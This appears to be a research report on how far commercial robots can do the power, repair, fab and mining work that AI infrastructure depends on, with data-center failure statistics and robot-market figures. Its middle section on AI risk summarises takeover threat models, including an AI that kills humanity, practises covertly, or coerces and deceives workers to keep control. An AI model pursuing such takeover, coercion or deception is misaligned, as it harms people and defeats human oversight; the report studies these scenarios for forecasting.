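# Does commercial robotics target the work that keeps AI infrastructure running?

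## The physical work that AI depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on physical equipment that people build, supply and repair. Their chips sit in servers in data centers, which depend on power plants, power lines, chip factories and mines. The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI systems, starting with the mines. Infrastructure work is the physical labor that keeps the stack's computing hardware running and supplied. It consists of replacing failed hardware, maintaining chip factories, repairing the grid, mining, and electrical and cooling work.

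Robot makers pursue jobs such as warehouse picking, car assembly and household chores. How much infrastructure work their robots can also do matters for AI safety, because an AI system that depends on human labor could not keep running without people. Forecasters disagree about how soon ordinary commercial development will end that dependence.

### From quartz to scrap

The silicon in AI chips comes from quartz. An account carried by technology24foryou (2025) traces a smartphone processor's 30,000-kilometer route from a quartz mine near Santiago de Compostela in northwest Spain. Miners drill, blast, load and haul, mostly with heavy machines that mechanics maintain. Globaia's map of the supply chain also includes copper, germanium, rare earths and tin. The next stage is refining, which yields neon gas, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use, and silicon pure enough for chips. People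 run the chemical plants that do this, test their output and fix leaks and clogs.

The refined silicon becomes thin discs called wafers, which go to a chip factory, or fab. Fab staff spend much of their time keeping the processing machines, called tools, within tolerance. An AI chip needs several such production lines. Epoch AI tracks three main components: advanced logic wafers from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins the two on one base. Other plants then build the packaged chips into accelerators, and the accelerators into servers for data center racks, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes. Workers have to fit the boards, plug in the cables and test the result.

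A live rack needs continuous electricity and cooling, and some of the work of providing them happens far from the data center. Nine operators at any given time make the decisions that keep the Texas grid stable, a spokesperson for the grid's manager told The Texas Tribune (2021). Plant crews and line crews maintain the equipment those operators control. At the data center, backup diesel generators need regular upkeep. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) lists the tasks: filtering the stored fuel, inspecting tank lids and seals every month, maintaining the hoses, running the engine monthly or at least quarterly, and doing a maintenance run about once a year. Technicians also service pumps and chillers and remove failed servers.

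Most chips probably leave service before they break. A data center has a fixed supply of power, and Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an operator benefits from using it for newer chips that earn several times as much per kilowatt. Workers then remove the old hardware and sort it for recycling or disposal. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists gold, silver, palladium and tantalum among the hardware's contents, along with lead solder, cadmium and mercury.

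### What fails first if the work stops

If all of this labor stopped on the same day, computing would fail in some places sooner than others, and the delay would depend on which kind of work was missing. Power would fail within hours or days. Broken parts would reduce the amount of working hardware over months and years. Without fabs and mines, machines could not be replaced or added, but this would have little effect on existing machines at first.

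The most detailed estimate of how long the grid would run without operators comes from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a serious answer to a reader's joke by SDStaff Una, an engineer with long experience of power-plant control rooms. Una writes that coal plants need an operator to answer a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, so many would shut down automatically within 12 to 18 hours. Gas pipelines would hold their pressure for one to three days. A nuclear plant might run for a few days to a week, and a hydroelectric dam for days or weeks. But the plants share one grid, and the grid would fail before the longest-running plants did. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went offline within a few hours, even though operators were trying to stop it. Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin after four to six hours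 and that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24.

That is a professional's judgment rather than a model's output, and it dates from when coal supplied about half of US electricity. Gas has since taken over much of coal's share. The change might stretch the first day somewhat, but it would also make more of the grid depend on pipelines that lose pressure within days.

After the grid fails, a data center can run only as long as its fuel lasts. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel, and many sites store enough for 48 or 72. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* puts the upper end at 96. If the generators start and run unattended, these reserves, added to Una's 24 hours, would keep a site running for a day and a half with the required minimum, three or four days with 48 or 72 hours of fuel,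 and five days with 96.

AI training can damage the equipment that powers it, because hundreds of thousands of chips raise and lower their power use in unison. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power specialists. Several described broken cranks on small gas engines, and others reported cracked turbines and batteries that needed replacing within months or even weeks. Leaving the grid does not help much. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) describes a site in Virginia that had to run on diesel when its own gas turbines went down for 24 hours.

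If workers were lost slowly rather than suddenly, Una thinks operators would have enough warning to split the grid into islands and ration what they had. Coal plants typically hold 45 to 60 days of fuel. But Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* that energy companies could run out of control-room staff within a few weeks, because one infection sends a whole shift into quarantine. They add that nuclear plants need refueling every 18 to 24 months, which requires hundreds of specialists to work close together.

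If the power stayed on, broken hardware would become the limit. The best recent figures come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, in which Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) recorded every interruption of a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. They counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and traced 78% of them to hardware. Faulty GPU memory was the most common cause, at 22.9%; network switches and cables accounted for 5.3%, and cooling for only 0.3%. They expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

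Few of those failures need a person immediately. Software finds the faulty server, removes it from the job and brings in a spare, and a reboot fixes some faults. But without technicians to repair the removed servers, the stock of spares would shrink, at an uncertain rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5% of hardware fails each month and that many cases need the vendor's own repair staff. If every such failure were permanent, 54 to 78% of the hardware would still work after one year and 16 to 48% after three. These estimates are pessimistic, since some failures clear up without repair. A Meta study mentioned in Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* found a failure rate of 9% a year, which would leave half the chips working after about seven years.

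Older machines lend some support to the slower rate. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke looked at published failure data for Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, the surviving share ranged from above 90% in the coolest positions to a little over 60% in the warmest. The critics in the Gulf News story who give AI chips two or three years are largely worried about profit, because newer chips make old ones not worth the electricity they use. That concern would matter little to an AI with no replacements coming, which would run old chips as long as they worked.

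All of these records, though, come from buildings with staff and working cooling. Pumps, batteries and generators may well fail before the chips do. Some of the repair labor also comes from off site. *SIGMA* (2025) found that outside companies' servicing schedules were the main limit on repair time for one cluster of about 2,000 accelerators.

Losing fabs and mines would take the longest to affect AI. Existing data centers could run until their parts wore out, but nothing would replace those parts and the stock of computing could not grow. How hard a restart would be is a matter of opinion, and neither participant in the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* had a measured case to cite. The journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined the whole semiconductor workforce gone, with the machines and textbooks left behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades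 to get the fabs going, because so much of the knowledge is tacit, such as which settings suit which machine and what goes wrong otherwise. He admitted that he does not know the industry well. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra answered that companies have a financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a capable enough AI might work out the rest by trial and error.

### Why this bears on AI risk

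In a 2022 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, takes that scenario literally and argues that if it happened in something like present society, the AI would stop working too. The power grid needs people to run it. GPUs last about five to seven years by the essay's estimate, and replacing them requires a global supply chain and engineers who carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads.

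The essay then considers objections to its argument. An AI might learn all the work by itself, but without testing every step it would be staking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with perfect hands would not be enough, because most people have good hands and still need years to learn a trade. The AI could practice first, but people would notice this much more easily than hidden intentions, since a chip factory or a private power grid is hard to conceal. It could coerce or persuade the workers it needs, but they are numerous and scattered over many countries. The essay concedes that an AI with no long-term goals might not care whether it survived, and replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power in the first place.

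One commenter objected that the essay never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial remedies. The objection is fair, because the argument works best against a sudden killing and applies much less to an AI that prepares for years, or that waits while companies automate the stack for their own reasons. The commenter agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and called the actual length of time an interesting question. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND reached a similar condition when his team looked for ways an AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he names four things an AI would need to do this, including the ability to carry on without humans to support it.

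Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, turned this condition into a milestone that forecasters can debate. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra stresses that capability is not enough, because an AI able to run power plants through robots may not manage to build and place those robots in time if people still do the work on the day they disappear. She considers this a strength of the definition. Once AI can do the work, she expects AI companies, fabs and their suppliers to race to hand it over, with regulation and physical bottlenecks adding a couple of years at most. This forecast depends on what businesses will pay for, so the current market for robots is evidence about it.

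Cotra later added a finer scale in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, based on what would happen to a sector's output if its human workers vanished. The first point is adequacy, when machines alone can produce something, however slowly. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow but would produce nothing without people. At parity, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse. Cotra applies the scale to both AI research and AI production, by which she means the whole stack. Self-sufficiency falls near the lower end, around adequacy in AI production, and she and Lee differ by decades on when to expect it.

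Dependence on human workers gives an AI a reason to keep some people alive but not to leave them in charge, so it isn't a reliable protection. Cotra herself thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical jobs for them because they were coerced or deceived. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, argues that force rarely has to kill many people to win. By its count, the Dutch once gave up resistance after 1,150 deaths in a population of nine million.

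### Four kinds of work and the critical gap

"Maintaining a data center" or "running a mine" covers tasks of very different difficulty for a machine. It helps to sort them into four kinds:

- Inspection: looking, listening and measuring, such as the monthly check of a fuel tank's seals.
- Transport and machine operation: moving material or driving equipment through a known task, as when a bulldozer pushes coal onto a power plant's conveyor.
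- Scheduled maintenance: planned work on equipment whose condition is mostly known, such as a generator's yearly service or the refueling of a reactor.
- Unplanned repair: finding out what has broken and putting it right, often in a cramped or damaged place. A cracked turbine belongs here, and so does a server that fails for no obvious reason.

A critical gap is a task that no deployed robot can do and without which computing would stop or could not be renewed. The word "deployed" reflects Cotra's point about capability, so a laboratory demonstration does not close a gap. The gaps also differ in urgency, since one in a power plant could stop computing within days, while one in a quartz mine might take years to have that effect. This report uses these four kinds of work and the critical gap to assess every case that follows, from data centers to mines.

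One task left undone can stop an otherwise automated chain, because each stage needs what the previous stage delivers. If the conveyor jams at a mine run almost entirely by robots and nobody can free it, the mine ships nothing. Doing the other 99% of the work faster does not make up for that, so, as Lee points out about a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at the mine to do the remaining 1%.

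## What commercial robots are sold to do

Factories are the oldest and best-documented market for robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts sales every year, which shows what customers paid for and leaves out demonstrations. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026) reports that factories installed 603,000 new robots that year, and 59% of them went to China. The IFR expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

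### Factory robots by customer and task

Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, divides the 542,076 robots installed worldwide in 2024 by customer. Electronics makers installed 128,899 (24%) and the car industry 126,088 (23%); the two have traded first place several times in recent years. Metal and machinery firms installed 88,777, plastics and chemical producers 26,491, and food companies 20,792. China had the same top three in 2025. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the electronics industry installed 96,400 robots, up 16% in a year. Car makers and their suppliers installed 78,900, up 38%, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, up 44%.

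These breakdowns don't list power companies, mines or data centers separately. Any robots they bought are among the 77,752 that went to all other industries in 2024 or the 73,277 whose buyers the IFR could not classify. The Japan Robot Association's *Orders, Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Applications* gives a total for all buyers outside manufacturing in Japan. They received 282 of the 37,816 robots shipped to customers inside the country in 2025, which is less than 1%. The true number may be higher, because another 3,059 went to unspecified buyers.

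Japanese makers also break down their robot shipments by use. They shipped 211,139 robots in 2025 and exported 82% of them, so the breakdown reflects demand well beyond Japan. Their total includes specialized machines that place components on circuit boards, so it is not directly comparable with the IFR's.

| Use of robots shipped by Japanese makers, 2025 (JARA) | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Material handling | 40,321 | 19.1% |
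| Welding | 38,518 | 18.2% |
| Cleanroom work, mostly in chipmaking | 28,658 | 13.6% |
| Assembly | 25,936 | 12.3% |
| Machining, mostly loading and unloading machines | 22,279 | 10.6% |
| Mounting components on circuit boards | 17,192 | 8.1% |
| Plastic molding | 5,975 | 2.8% |
| Stacking and unstacking pallets | 3,812 | 1.8% |
| Painting | 2,394 | 1.1% |
| Other uses | 13,145 | 6.2% |
| Unspecified | 12,909 | 6.1% |

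Material handling, machine loading and pallet stacking make up 31% of the total. Adding cleanroom robots, which mainly carry wafers and glass panels, raises the share to 44%. Most of the rest is welding, assembly and board mounting, in which a robot repeats a programmed operation on parts that arrive in a known position. On the scale of four kinds of work, nearly all of this is transport and machine operation.

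JARA's shipment table has no row for repair. Repair robots could be counted in the "other" and unspecified rows, which together hold 12% of shipments. But JARA gives separate rows to soldering, with seven robots, and mechanical cutting, with nine, so a repair market of any significant size would probably have its own row too.

Chipmakers are large customers for robots. The cleanroom total includes 26,628 robots for semiconductor plants, about one in eight of all robots shipped. A typical one lifts a wafer out of a sealed carrier, aligns it, places it in a tool's processing chamber, then returns it. I-Connect007's *Robot Orders Hold Steady in Q1 2026* reports that North American orders from semiconductor and electronics firms rose 31.7% in units and 79.2% in revenue from a year earlier, so average revenue per robot rose about 36%. The US market started from a low base, however, as electronics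 accounted for only about 3,000 of the roughly 38,500 robots installed there in 2025, according to the IFR.

Robots already do essential work in one part of the AI production stack. They move wafers through the tools in a modern fab, which could hardly run without them. But they don't service those tools, and somebody has to maintain the robots too.

These statistics do miss some machines that matter to infrastructure. IFR's *World Robotics 2025* (2025), a press presentation, excludes remote-controlled drones and autonomous cars from its definition of a robot, so the count leaves out a drone that a pilot flies along a utility's power line.

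### Robots outside the factory

The IFR counts robots that work outside industrial production separately, as service robots. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 of them for professional use in 2025, according to the IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 (47%) were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots, which mostly guide visitors or give information, were the second-largest group, and cleaning robots, mostly floor cleaners, were the third. Many customers rent their robots, and in the United States renting is already the main way businesses get transport robots.

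The IFR puts inspection and maintenance robots in their own class, but that class was not among the top five in 2024, which were transport, hospitality, cleaning, agriculture and security. IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom* gives sales of 102,900 units for transport and more than 42,000 for hospitality, and IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* gives a total of just over 199,000. That leaves about 54,000 for all other classes. Cleaning, agriculture and security each sold at least as many robots as inspection and maintenance, so inspection and maintenance made up at most a quarter of the remainder. That is at most about 13,500 robots, or 7% of the market, and much of it would be inspection rather than maintenance.

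The ceiling applies only to the companies that answered the IFR's survey, 293 of 944 known manufacturers. The sample changes every year, and the IFR strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. Transport's share of units fell from 52% in 2024 to 47% in 2025, but the change in sample alone may explain the drop.

IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) offers journalists dozens of photographs of robots that weld car bodies, stack liquor boxes, pick cosmetics and cut cheese, but none of a robot repairing equipment. The closest to infrastructure work shows a mobile factory from the Italian firm Comau that installs solar trackers, the mounts that turn panels toward the sun. The closest to maintenance shows a mechanic setting up the vision system on an industrial robot.

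### Warehouses

Amazon has the largest known fleet of warehouse robots. In July 2025 it announced its millionth robot, with the fleet spread across more than 300 sites. Most are low, wheeled machines with one job. Each drives under a tall set of fabric shelves, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the ordered item and puts it in a tote. Conveyors move the tote to packing. People pack many orders by hand, and machines pack others in a box or paper bag cut to size. Robotic arms then sort the sealed packages by destination, and a wheeled robot called Proteus moves carts of them toward the loading dock.

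Robots that move shelves need almost no human control, because they follow marked floors in areas closed to people. Picking is much harder, because the items differ in shape and stiffness and sit jammed together in cloth bins. In May 2025, Amazon introduced Vulcan, an arm with force sensors, to do this work. The company said Vulcan could pick and stow about 75% of the items in its warehouses at speeds comparable to its employees', and would call for a person when it met an item it could not move.

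Stowing, or putting new stock on the shelves, has the better public record. *Stow: Robotic Packing of Items into Fabric Pods* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) reports more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse, at human levels of speed and packing density. This is paid work at scale, and it involves contact with cluttered, flexible objects, which older industrial robots avoided. It is still transport in the sense used here. The robot moves an item from one known place to another, and when it fails, a person deals with the item.

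Robots that move goods still need people to fix them, and this repair work has grown with the fleet. Amazon said that its most automated warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needed 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering roles because of its advanced robotics. One site is weak evidence for a general rule, and the number of such workers per package might still fall.

### Car plants

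Robot arms have welded and painted car bodies for decades. Car makers are now testing humanoid robots to feed parts to those arms and to the assembly line, a job that people have mostly done until now.

The longest trial with detailed public data was an 11-month deployment of the Figure 02 humanoid at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, which its American maker, Figure, described in November 2025. The robot took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them together. Each part had to land within 5 millimeters of its intended position. Figure's targets were a cycle of 84 seconds, more than 99% correct placements per shift, and no human intervention. By the company's account, the robots ran for over 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. They worked without teleoperation, but people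 had to maintain them, and Figure reported that the forearm failed most often.

Mercedes-Benz has tested humanoids too. Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics models had picked and packed car parts on the company's production lines with 96% success. This proof of concept was a strong result for a general-purpose robot outside a laboratory. Whether 96% is enough depends on how much a failure disrupts the work. If the figure counts single attempts and a robot makes one every minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. A nearby worker could fix most of those failures in seconds, but an unstaffed line might stop at the first one.

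Hyundai's large robot numbers are still plans. In January 2026, the carmaker and its subsidiary Boston Dynamics said that Atlas humanoids would start sequencing parts at Hyundai's plant near Savannah, Georgia, in 2028. Sequencing means laying out components in the order the line will need them. The robots would move on to assembling components by 2030. The companies also announced a factory able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028, but that capacity is weak evidence of how many robots anyone will buy.

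All three car makers chose parts handling as the first task for robots. Like warehouse work, this falls under transport and machine operation. Hyundai's later plans for assembly would require finer manipulation, but an assembly worker, unlike someone repairing the same car line, knows in advance which part goes where.

### Homes

Households are the biggest robot market by number of units. The IFR counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, mainly simple, mass-market domestic machines. General-purpose home robots are a tiny and much newer business.

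The company 1X opened orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, at $20,000 outright or $499 a month, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. NEO was meant to do simple tasks on its own, such as opening doors and fetching objects. Owners could book a 1X employee to guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot that month, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every task she saw, including loading three items into a dishwasher, which took five minutes.

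Figure has shown more autonomy, though in its own demonstrations. In January 2026 it published a four-minute run in which a humanoid, without a human operator, unloaded a dishwasher, walked across a kitchen, put the dishes away and reloaded the machine. One successful run shows that the robot can do the sequence but not how often it fails, which would matter a lot to a household.

Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models to control many kinds of robots, has published more systematic tests. In November 2025 it reported on a model that learns from its own attempts and from human corrections. The robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. To fold a shirt, a robot has to pull it from a pile, find its edges, flatten it, fold it and add it to a stack. On some of the hardest tasks, the new training more than doubled the number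 completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. People provided demonstrations and corrections during training, and the finished model then ran by itself.

Household chores are harder to sort into the four kinds of work than warehouse jobs are. Putting dishes away is transport and folding laundry is routine handling, but homes are less orderly than factories and every pile of laundry is different, so chores are a harder test of manipulation than most factory work. Still, a folding robot doesn't have to diagnose anything, and it can refold a shirt it folded badly.

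### Who buys humanoid robots

Counts of humanoid robots differ widely, partly because definitions differ. The research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments in 2025 at about 13,000. The IFR counted about 7,000 because it included only robots taller than 140 centimeters and intended for commercial or professional use beyond research and entertainment. The height limit alone excludes the G1, a popular model from the Chinese maker Unitree that is about 130 centimeters tall. Even the higher count is small compared with the 603,000 industrial robots installed that year.

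APP's *China's humanoid robot industry surges to commanding global lead* (2026) cites an industry report that puts China's shipments at more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, 97% of the world total. That is about three times Omdia's figure for all of 2025, although the two sources may not count the same machines.

A robot that has been shipped is not necessarily doing paid work. According to Unitree's share prospectus, research and education brought in nearly three quarters of the company's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industrial customers accounted for only a small part. Other customers buy or rent humanoids to perform at shows and greet visitors. Still others buy them to produce training data. Several of the largest orders that the Chinese maker UBTech announced in 2025 came from regional data-collection centers, where people repeatedly guide robots through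 tasks so that AI models can learn from the recordings, whether or not the tasks themselves are useful.

Sales announcements can also overstate demand by giving a maximum rather than firm orders. In December 2025, 1X and the investment firm EQT agreed to make up to 10,000 NEO robots available between 2026 and 2030 to companies that EQT owns. Each company still has to decide whether it wants any, so the total could be smaller.

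No public count shows how many humanoids do factory work that justifies their cost. The IFR's assessment suggests that the number was low in 2025. According to the IFR, most current applications are still specialized and often need teleoperation, and the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry, is holding back adoption. In a presentation a year earlier, it had found "no massive use today" and described true multipurpose humanoids as far off. The IFR's members include makers of conventional robot arms, which compete with humanoids for the same factory jobs, so it has a reason to be skeptical. But its standard for success is fair. The IFR's *Top 5 global robotics trends 2026* argues that humanoids must match conventional automation on cycle times, energy use and maintenance costs. A robot that moves parts around a factory, for example, has to beat a conveyor belt, which is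 cheap and reliable.

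## Replacing failed hardware in data centers

Data centers have no widely used machine for repairing their computers. When a part fails permanently, a technician walks to the rack, pulls the part out and plugs in a replacement. Much of this resembles the picking and placing that warehouse robots do, but the parts are fragile, sit among dense cabling, and must make electrical or optical contact when plugged in. Meta is testing robots for this work, and the companies that design AI hardware are changing it so that fewer repairs need to be done by hand.

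### What breaks in an AI cluster

Interruptions to AI training became less frequent at Meta between 2024 and 2026. In its technical report *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, cites 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days in Meta's 2024 run on up to 16,384 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is at least 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The newer run described in the opening section had 2.3.

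Better handling of faulty processors explains much of the change. Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists the causes of the 2024 interruptions on his website and attributes 148 of the 419 to faulty GPUs. In the newer run, Salpekar and colleagues attributed only 50 of 678 to faulty GPU computation, which they credit to earlier fixes and a policy of quickly isolating GPUs that malfunction. The most common cause after memory, at 18%, was devices on PCIe, the standard connection between a server's main processor and its GPUs, drives and network cards. Some of these devices were solid-state drives that a firmware bug had locked into read-only mode.

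Newer chips may be less reliable at first. Lablup studied a cluster of 63 servers with Nvidia's B200 GPUs in late 2025 and recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day, about twice Meta's rate. The sample is small, though, and includes slowdowns that Meta may not have counted. Five of the failures were in NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs.

The network adds a huge number of small parts. Many of its links are optical. In these links, a transceiver, a plug-in module about the size of a finger, turns electrical signals into light and sends them down a glass fiber. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on the company's networking equipment, describes hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables in a large new cluster. Dust from the construction site can settle on their connectors and cause errors or make a link "flap", which means it repeatedly drops out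 and comes back.

Optical transceivers fail more often than copper cables, according to *SHIFT* (2025), which cites production data from two cloud companies. Alibaba attributed 15.8% of its training failures to the network, with 9.1% due to network cards and 6.7% to optics. In clusters that use InfiniBand, a common type of high-speed network, Microsoft's Azure cloud attributed 8.3% of failures to the network. In Alibaba figures that *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reproduces, 0.057% of the links between servers and their rack switches fail each month, as do 0.051% of the switches. At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 such links would lose about 57 a month, or roughly two a day.

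Failure rates for power supplies and coolant fittings are harder to find. Neither Meta's list of causes nor Lablup's includes either part. Both lists count disruptions to computing, so they would omit a power supply that failed while a second one kept the server running.

As at Meta, many of Lablup's failures did not need a person immediately. Nvidia's GPUs report numbered error codes, each with a prescribed first response. For ten of Lablup's 17 failures, that response was automatic correction or a command to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. A person has to step in when the fault keeps coming back, and a few machines can cause many of the problems. Over 73 days, three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training job. Some of those exclusions were precautions, so they only roughly indicate how many machines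 needed repair.

### From alarm to working server

Suppose a GPU fails in one of Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks, where the processors sit in flat, drawer-like units called compute trays. Software does most of the diagnosis. In a large training job, every GPU regularly waits for the others, so one failure can freeze them all, and the software has to find the one holding up the rest. Meta's software collects traces from all the GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and follows the chain of waiting back to the server that stopped first. Salpekar and colleagues tested it with about 1,500 deliberate faults. The software identified the right server 97.8% of the time and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the other cases.

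Some faults still take people a long time to find. A GPU can return wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted data and similar numerical problems to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days. Meta now has a tool that runs the same piece of training several times on a suspect server and compares the results, which should match if the server is healthy.

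Once a spare has taken over the faulty server's work, a technician gets a repair ticket describing the fault and its location. The rest of the rack can keep running while the technician shuts down the failed server tray, unplugs its cables and detaches it from the coolant pipes. Quick-disconnect fittings let the technician remove the tray without draining the coolant loop, according to servicing guidance from RDP, a hardware vendor. A tray weighs 30 to 60 kilograms, so the job requires lifting equipment. After sliding in the replacement, the technician reconnects it, tightens the fittings to a specified torque and checks for leaks. The server must pass its tests before it returns to work.

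RDP's figure for such a repair is four hours, but only if a spare tray is in the country. If the spare has to clear customs, the outage can last two weeks.

A failed optical link calls for more trial and error, because nobody knows at first which of its parts is to blame. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe the order in which Microsoft's technicians try the possible remedies:

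1. Reseat the transceiver, which means pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and plugging it back in. This reboots the module and can restore contact where the gold has corroded.
2. Clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber. An 800-gigabit link uses a cable with eight fibers, and the technician has to clean and inspect each one.
3. Replace the transceiver and, if that fails, the cable. A new cable usually has to go into the trunks that run beside and above the racks.
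4. Replace the network card, line card or switch at the end of the link.

Technicians try one repair at a time and move on to the next only if the link fails again. Reseating, the simplest repair, is surprisingly effective. But any of these repairs can cause new failures, because moving one fiber out of the way may disturb its neighbors. Because of that risk and the cost of labor, operators do little preventive maintenance. Hong and colleagues estimate that a physical repair usually takes days, or hours if it is urgent.

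Replacing failed hardware is unplanned repair on the scale of four kinds of work, but it is unusually orderly. Software does much of the diagnosis, the racks stand in known positions, and the same few hand movements recur thousands of times. A robot that could not learn this work would be unlikely to manage repairs to a storm-damaged power line.

### Robots on patrol

Fortune (2026) reports that technology companies use four-legged robots to patrol their AI sites, and that Boston Dynamics, which makes a model called Spot, describes demand from AI firms as high. These robots inspect the sites but don't repair anything. If one detects an open door or an overheating rack, it still has to alert somebody who can deal with it.

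The data center company Switch once promoted a robot sentry and later quietly removed it from its website, according to the trade publication DCD. DCD's 2021 review of data center robotics found slow progress and many failures.

### Meta's trials

Meta has gone further by testing robots on the equipment itself. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers about the trials.

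Some of Meta's robots have moved beyond testing. According to tbreak, a self-driving tugger hauls heavy server racks and a wheeled machine tracks inventory at sites including Iowa and Virginia. Both jobs are also common in warehouses. The inventory machine can get stuck on corners and cables. Meta is also testing it for inspecting failures, but its grayscale camera cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers complain about the robots' charging time and have to move some robots between buildings by hand.

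The newer trials cover three repair tasks. Meta has tested two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics on network cabling at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. It is also testing a Kinova Gen3 robotic arm for power-cycling (switching a server off and on again). ABB machines reseat components at the Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio. Techstrong IT describes them as four-wheeled robots with a six-axis arm, and TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* compares their form to a scissor lift, a shape that presumably lets the arm reach the top of a rack.

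After more than a year of trials, the Watney robots still work under supervision and more slowly than human technicians. TechRepublic gives no speed or success rate for any of the robots, so it is hard to say how close they are to doing useful work.

The most quoted number from the trials, 80%, comes from a Meta worker who told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. TechRadar turned this into a much stronger claim, warning that robots could replace 80% of the human roles before long. The worker's figure is useful mainly as an insider's estimate of how much of a technician's day goes on cables. The other 20% of the work would still require someone on site, though one technician might then cover several times as many racks.

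Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are built for the largest AI workloads. The trials therefore use simpler equipment than the machines where failures cost the most. Robot arms could improve, but the hardware changes every year or two, and a robot that can service one rack may have more trouble with the next.

Helen Oleynikova, who runs the startup Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field has had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution." She hopes to sell such a solution, so she has a reason to talk down existing ones, but the accounts of Meta's trials don't contradict her. If she is right, replacing a failed part was still a critical gap in August 2026, although spare machines make it slower to take effect than most other gaps.

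Meta does not present the robots as a way to cut jobs. Francis Brennan, a spokesperson, said that the country has a major shortage of skilled workers for its infrastructure boom and needs "more workers, not fewer". The company has started programs meant to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. Meta is adding data centers so quickly that it could automate much of the work in each one and still hire. Its demand for repair robots comes partly from the shortage of workers, and will probably last as long as the construction boom does.

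### Microsoft's self-maintaining data center

In 2024, Hong and colleagues at Microsoft proposed the most complete plan for taking people out of this work. In what they called a self-maintaining system, the software that detects a failure also sends a robot to fix it. They expected this to cut repair times from hours or days to minutes. The software could also warn which cables a robot was about to touch and move work off the neighboring servers first.

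They borrowed their stages of automation from the levels used for self-driving cars. The starting point, Level 0, is a technician working by hand, and four stages lead away from it:

| Level | Who does the repair |
|---|---|
| 1. Operator assistance | A technician, using an automated device |
| 2. Partial automation | A robot on specialized tasks, with a person supervising it or controlling it from a distance |
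| 3. High automation | A robot on whole tasks from start to finish, with limited supervision |
| 4. Full automation | Robots on every repair, without supervision |

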